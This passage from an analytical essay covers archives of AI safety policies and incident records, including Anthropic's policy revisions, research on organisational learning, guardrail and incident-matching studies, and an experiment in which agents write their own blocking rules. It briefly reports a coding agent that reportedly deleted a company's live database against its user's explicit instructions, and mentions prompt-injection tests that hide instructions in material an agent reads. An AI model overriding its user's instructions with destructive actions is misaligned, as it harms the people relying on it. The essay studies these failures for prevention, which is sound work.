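An archive of "lost" rules is biased because it encourages readers to see every change as a loss. Some rules should be dropped, for example because they rest on a mistaken idea of the danger or take up time that people could spend on a better safeguard. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safety measures, because it had concluded that abilities at that level did not require them. If that conclusion was right, the old rule would have wasted effort on unnecessary measures.

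Anthropic also warned from the start that it would revise the policy. It wrote in 2023 that it was building the airplane while flying it, and that rules for much more capable models would almost certainly not last. On this view, the 2026 rewrite was part of how the policy was meant to work.

Critics answer that the company had encouraged people to rely on the promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Both sides have a point, since the text allowed for changes but employees apparently described the commitment as firm. An entry should therefore record both a rule's wording and what the company told people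 about it.

The best way to judge a change is probably to ask what people learned between adopting the rule and removing it. Anthropic's finding that its tests gave ambiguous results was new information. The argument about competitors was less new, since the company had already written in a footnote to its 2023 policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The footnote was about how to measure danger, not when to pause, but it shows that Anthropic had considered competitive pressure and meant to resist it. By 2026 the company had also seen that governments were slower to act than it had hoped.

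Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, and the company has acted consistently with it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but proposes laws that would slow all developers down. The new policy has also brought benefits, such as risk reports that outsiders can dispute, as METR did. Still, Anthropic gave up a policy that could require it to stop regardless of what its rivals did, which is a real loss even if the exchange was worthwhile.

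The archive could reduce its bias by using neutral labels, such as "replaced", "suspended" and "lapsed", and by listing rules that became stricter. Counting broken promises would also make a company that makes only vague promises, which can never be broken, look better than one that promised something specific and later changed it. Anthropic describes its new safety goals as public but nonbinding, so the archive should note beside each rule whether it is binding.

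### Who keeps the archive

The policy texts take little space to store. The current version of Anthropic's policy has 21 pages, and a decade of policies from every large developer would fit on a memory stick. Most of the work is reading each new version and describing what changed. AGORA's outdated entry and the AI Incident Database's reliance on two editors suggest that this work is hard to sustain.

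If an archive needed one full-time editor and a little computing, costing $150,000 a year, it would take a $5 million endowment paying out 3% a year to fund it. Grants are easier to get but usually last only a few years, while a failure that makes an old rule relevant may come decades later. AI companies could easily afford the $5 million, but an archive that depended on them would have a reason to describe their changes favorably. A fixed payment from several companies into an endowment they do not control would reduce that problem.

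A safety policy can be lost if the only copy is on the company's own website. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available. Government pages move too. The first version of Anthropic's policy linked to a White House page about commitments AI companies had made in July 2023. By May 2025 a new administration had taken over the website, and version 2.2 linked instead to a copy at the National Archives, which had a duty to preserve the page.

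Links to Anthropic's policy have also changed. In mid-November 2026, Zinner's newsletter linked to a copy of version 3.4 on one of the company's servers. By 2 December, Anthropic's policy page (2026) linked to a copy on a different server. The file name was the same, so the text probably was too, but checking this requires a copy of the earlier file.

A company can also alter a page without moving it. An archive can guard against this by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter of a file. If the archive sends the hash to several outside organisations on the day it saves a policy, anyone can later confirm that neither the company nor the archive has changed the saved text. The hash does not help if every copy of the file disappears, so the archive also needs other organisations to keep copies.

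In 1998 Stanford's library started LOCKSS, short for "lots of copies keep stuff safe", to preserve academic journals. Each participating library keeps its own copy, and the libraries' computers regularly compare them. If one copy differs from most of the others, it can be repaired from theirs. An archive of safety rules could use a similar arrangement, preferably with libraries in several countries, so that no single government, bankruptcy or lawsuit could remove every copy.

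The US Securities and Exchange Commission already keeps every version of a company's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it removed a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A law requiring developers to file their safety policies in the same way would preserve every version without relying on volunteers, though someone would still have to read them.

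Copies also have to make sense to people who were not there. *A tape I cannot read* describes a backup tape whose owner has no machine to read it and no longer knows how the files were stored, so the files are unreadable even if they are intact. Similarly, someone reading a safety rule in 2050 will not understand "ASL-3", Anthropic's name for one of its levels of protection, without the document that defines it. Each entry should therefore explain its terms and include the definitions.

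Even a clear and durable warning can fail to reach the people who need it. Hundreds of stones along Japan's northeastern coast mark tsunamis from as long as 600 years ago, and Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* counts them among the messages that later generations failed to receive. An archive of safety rules has one advantage over the stones because its keepers know when a warning will matter. An organisation could require anyone who proposes to relax a rule to attach its archive entry to the proposal, so that approvers see the original reason and every earlier exception before they decide.

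## Whether failure archives prevent repeat failures

The case for keeping an archive of failures depends on three claims: organisations learn from failure, people who were not there can learn from written records, and databases of such records make later failures rarer. There is good evidence that organisations learn from failure. The evidence about written records is mostly discouraging, and almost nobody has measured whether databases prevent failures.

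### How organisations learn and forget

Rocket launches are a good test of whether organisations learn, because a rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, and a failure is hard to hide. In a 2010 study of orbital launches worldwide between 1957 and 2004, the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly.

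One likely reason is that nobody has cause to look for a problem after a success. In October 2002, foam fell from the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and dented a ring on one of its boosters. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam fatally damaged Columbia.

Other researchers have estimated how fast organizations forget. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard would keep only about 3% of its accumulated knowledge after a year without production. Peter Thompson (2007) re-examined the yards with better data and estimated a loss of roughly 4–6% a month, which would leave about half or more after a year. The gap between the estimates shows how hard forgetting is to measure. Both estimates concern how efficiently the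 yards built ships, not how safely.

A study of 36 pizza shops by Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) is more relevant to shared archives. The shops belonged to the same chain but had ten owners. Shops benefited from the experience of other shops with the same owner, but not from that of shops with different owners. An archive that serves many companies has to overcome the same barrier between owners.

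Experiments have also tested debriefs, in which people discuss a task after finishing it. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who had none. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real work.

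These results make it likely that post-mortem meetings help the people who attend them, but they are much weaker evidence that archives help their readers. People in a debrief discuss something they have just done, whereas a reader of an archive has to learn from strangers' experience. Rocket engineers may also have remembered the lessons of a failure, or learned them while redesigning the rocket, without reading a report.

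### Records that people do not use

NASA has kept a searchable database of lessons from its projects since the 1990s. In March 2012 the agency's independent inspector general reported that project managers rarely consulted the database or added to it, contrary to NASA's rules and guidance. Most NASA centres had contributed very little for several years. The inspector general blamed inconsistent policy, uneven funding and weak monitoring, and doubted that the system was still of much value.

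Congress's auditors had found weaknesses in how NASA shared its lessons ten years before the 2012 audit, and the agency had been slow to fix them. The 2012 audit doesn't show that the lessons were useless, since few managers had tried them.

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, a longtime safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought this kind of forgetting was normal. His book *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) argues that organisations have no memory and that accidents therefore recur, often in the same company. After an accident, the company adds a safeguard. Years later, when the people who remember the accident have moved on, someone notices that the safeguard is slow or expensive, the company drops it, and the accident happens again.

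Kletz drew on many cases, but he chose them because the accidents had recurred, so they can't show how often a lesson lasts. His remedies still seem sensible. He wanted companies to write the reason for a rule, and the accident behind it, into the rule. He also wanted every control room to have a folder of old accident reports that new staff had to read. Both remedies put the record in front of the person doing the work, whereas NASA's managers had to remember to search for it.

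### Hospitals and airlines

In 2000 Britain's Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory*, a report on how the health service could learn from its errors. One example was the mistaken injection of drugs into the spine, which had killed or paralysed at least 13 patients since 1985. The department aimed to eliminate such cases by the end of 2001. In January 2001, doctors in Nottingham injected vincristine, a cancer drug that must only go into a vein, into the spine of 18-year-old Wayne Jowett, and he died a month later.

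The danger was already well known, so another report would have added little. A better remedy was to supply the drug in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, because a doctor is much less likely to connect a bag to a spinal needle by mistake.

The national system for reporting patient safety incidents in England and Wales opened in 2003 and eventually received more than two million reports a year. But a system can receive many reports and still miss many injuries. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department examined events that harmed hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and found that staff had not reported 86% of them to their hospitals' reporting systems. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report.

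Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting systems and found some changes in procedures but little evidence that patients became safer. Carl Macrae (2016), who studies safety in health care and aviation, argues that hospitals copied aviation's habit of collecting reports but collect too many and put too little effort into investigating them and acting on the results. Software companies have a similar problem, as they often leave action items unfinished.

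The lack of evidence does not prove that hospital reporting fails. The number of reports is a poor guide to safety, so researchers would need an independent measure of harm, such as a regular review of randomly chosen patient records, to detect an improvement.

Defenders of reporting usually point to aviation. According to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), the risk of death on commercial flights worldwide fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. NASA's confidential reporting system opened in 1976, near the start of this improvement.

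But airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators, new crew training and automatic warnings during those years. The TWA crash that led to NASA's system also led the FAA to require airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. If fewer planes then flew into mountains, the reports and the alarms could both have helped. Reporting probably contributed, since it can reveal which alarms and procedures pilots need, but we can't tell how much from the overall trend. The collision near Reagan National Airport happened despite earlier reports.

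### Turning a record into a safeguard

Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Someone has to convert a record into something that affects the next system. The main options are a test, a checklist and a design rule. For the clothing shop's chatbot, they might look like this:

| Form | What the shop would do | How it could fail |
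|---|---|---|
| Test | After every policy change, software asks the chatbot 50 refund questions and compares the answers with the returns page | It covers only the questions somebody wrote |
| Checklist | Before launch, the team confirms which documents the chatbot uses and who updates them | A busy team ticks the box without looking |
| Design rule | The chatbot takes its answers from the returns page that customers see | The page itself may be wrong or incomplete |

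A design rule usually gives the strongest protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the incident. It is also the hardest to write from a news report, since its author has to know what caused the failure, while someone writing a test needs only the question and the right answer.

Archives can also reveal gaps in existing tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its 487 records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every InjecAgent test, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But the registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user repeatedly told it not to make any changes. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still do this. InjecAgent also covers only three of the registry's 12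 categories of system.

Employees of a company that sells security products for agents compiled the registry, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is easy to confirm from the design of the tests. The registry can't show which safeguards work, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't mention how any safeguard performed.

### Matching past incidents to new products

A team has to find the incidents that matter to its product before it can write a test. According to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the AIID's founding paper, engineers would look through the archive to learn about the conditions their systems would face. The paper recommended collecting several reports on each incident, partly because more varied wording makes the incident easier to find.

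Engineers still have to think to search. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), a case study on the AIID's blog, describes a way to do the searching for them. Trustible, a company that helps organisations manage their AI systems and sponsors the AIID, developed the method.

Trustible searches for relevant incidents by comparing what systems are for, because searching by vendor or model name works badly. A popular model has been involved in many incidents that are irrelevant to a given product, and the most useful incident may involve a different model. Trustible uses a language model to write a plausible statement of the system's purpose for each incident, as someone might have written it before the failure. The language model also reduces the customer's description of a planned product to its purpose. Software then looks for statements with similar meanings.

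If a programmer plans to use an AI tool that suggests code while she types, the method could find an incident in which another company's tool produced code without the required licence. It could also help an engineer building a chatbot for delivery questions find the case of the coat, even if the archive filed it under "refunds". Kornilova and colleagues warn that the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and that finding no match does not mean there is no risk. They don't report whether Trustible's customers had fewer failures.

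A past incident can be relevant to a product with a different purpose. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that compares features such as the technology, the users and the kind of output, as well as purpose. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested an incident in which users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. Both products hold private information that the wrong person might see.

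The tool draws on 2,034 incidents. In 246 comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the tool's suggestions to those of a simpler text search 86% of the time. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool, so this result partly measures how well the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. In a sample of 50 comparisons, a researcher on the team agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, including graduate students and researchers, to plan a risk assessment, use the tool and then revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But there was no comparison group, so the higher ratings may have come from spending more time on the plans rather than from the tool. The study also did not count failures in any product.

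### What developers expect to go wrong

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and its known risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face and compared the risks in them with 869 incidents in the AIID.

Most of the cards contained nothing to compare. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Removing copies left 2,672 cards with original text.

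| Type of risk | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

In their model cards, developers wrote a great deal about biased or faulty output and very little about people using their models for fraud. A developer who looked through the AI Incident Database (AIID) before writing a card might notice this gap. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a card's risk section from similar models' cards and AIID incidents, giving priority to risks that have already caused harm.

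However, the percentages are a poor guide to how developers should divide their attention. The AIID contains incidents that journalists cover, and a fake video of a politician is more newsworthy than a model that misreads long documents. Many models on Hugging Face also can't produce video. Even a better model card is still a record that somebody has to read and act on.

### Whether guardrails would have stopped past incidents

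Companies often pair a chatbot with a guardrail, which is separate software that checks messages and can block harmful ones. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guardrails would have caught real failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, mostly from the AIID, and found 68 harmful conversations with enough of the text preserved. They also wrote a version of each in which the chatbot behaved properly. A good guardrail should flag the original and accept the corrected version.

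The researchers tried ten moderation systems, and also asked three general-purpose language models to do the same job. The table gives a selection.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
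| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |

LLM Guard caught the most of the ten moderation systems, but it also objected to about half of the corrected conversations. Few companies could use a filter that raises so many false alarms. (The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, but that is the share of its alarms that were false.)

Misinformation was the most common problem, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. Most filters look for insults, threats and similar content, and cannot check statements against a company's policies. For example, "You have 60 days to return the coat" is a polite sentence, so a shop's guardrail could detect that it was wrong only by checking the returns page.

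The general-purpose models did much better, and newer ones would probably score higher still. But Le Jeune and colleagues made the task easier by giving them a list of hazards based on the same incidents. Some systems also got credit for flagging a harmful conversation when they had flagged only the user's message. And a flag prevents harm only if the company blocks the reply, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what the guardrails would have stopped.

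This is still one of the most practical examples of using an archive. A company can run the 68 conversations through its own guardrail before launch to see which failures it would repeat.

### The closest thing to a measured reduction

No published study appears to show that access to an incident database reduced repeat failures in deployed AI products. The nearest result comes from an experiment with AI agents on test tasks. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that detects when an agent has caused harm, gives it instructions for limiting the damage, and has it write a rule to block similar plans in future.

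In one case, an agent preparing a report copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The system had the agent delete the copy, and the agent then wrote a rule against plans that copy files from system folders into users' folders. The rule works like an action item from a post-mortem, except that it applies immediately.

The researchers gave three kinds of agent a set of risky tasks and ran each set three times. The agents started with no rules, then wrote rules after each round and kept them.

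| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The fall is too large to be chance, and a few rules prevented many incidents. But the agents faced the same tasks in every round, so the results show that the rules prevent very close repeats and are weaker evidence that they prevent merely similar failures. The researchers also based the instructions for detecting harm on the list of dangers in the test sets, and a company seldom has such a list in advance.

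A rule that blocked everything would also reduce incidents to zero, so false alarms matter. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on 85 harmless tasks, and it raised no false alarms. However, the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for other reasons, which makes that part of the test less convincing.

The experiment also leaves out the steps where human archives most often fail. The system attaches each rule to the agent, so the agent can't forget it, move to another job or decide not to search for it. This may be the best reason to expect archives to work better for AI agents than they did for NASA's managers.

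### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing study would give some of a group of similar teams relevant failure records before they launch a product, then compare how often each team repeats a recorded failure. Research on surgical checklists shows why a comparison group matters. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals in different countries adopted a checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted one. Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so neither could fully separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes.

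Suppose several hundred companies are about to launch customer-service chatbots. Researchers could assign them at random to three groups:

- One group gets a general guide to AI risks.
- Another gets the ten past incidents that best match its product.
- The last gets the same ten incidents and a ready-made test for each.

The comparison with the general guide matters because any advice might make a team more careful. If the teams with records did no better than those with the guide, the records would have added nothing. If only the teams with tests improved, archives should spend more on writing tests.

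The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a repeat. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A workable definition would require the same mechanism and the same kind of harm, such as an outdated document that costs a customer money. The researchers could then report the share of teams with at least one repeat and the number of repeats per thousand conversations.

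Researchers could not rely on the companies' own reports, because teams that had read about a failure would be more likely to notice it and so might report more failures while having fewer. Outside testers should put the same questions to every chatbot, without knowing which group it belongs to, and repeat them after every policy change.

The number of teams needed depends on how much the records help. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

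n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams that repeat a failure in the two groups being compared. If records cut the share from 30% to 15%, each group needs about 118 teams. If they cut it only to 20%, each needs about 290. Three groups would then require 870 companies, which is a lot to recruit, though a large cloud provider has many more customers than that.

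As a cheaper first step, researchers could have several hundred AI agents each build a chatbot for an invented shop, some with the records and some without, and then test the chatbots. This would show whether the records contain enough information to prevent a repeat, but not whether a busy company would read them, so the trial with real companies would still be necessary.

The trial should run for at least two years, because Kletz's argument is about what happens after people leave. It should also count new kinds of failure, in case teams that concentrate on ten old incidents miss them. Even a large trial would probably include too few deaths or major break-ins to compare the groups, so its results would apply mainly to common, less serious failures.

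Trustible could start something similar without recruiting anyone. It could turn on its incident matching for a randomly chosen half of its willing customers a year before the rest, and have outsiders test both groups.
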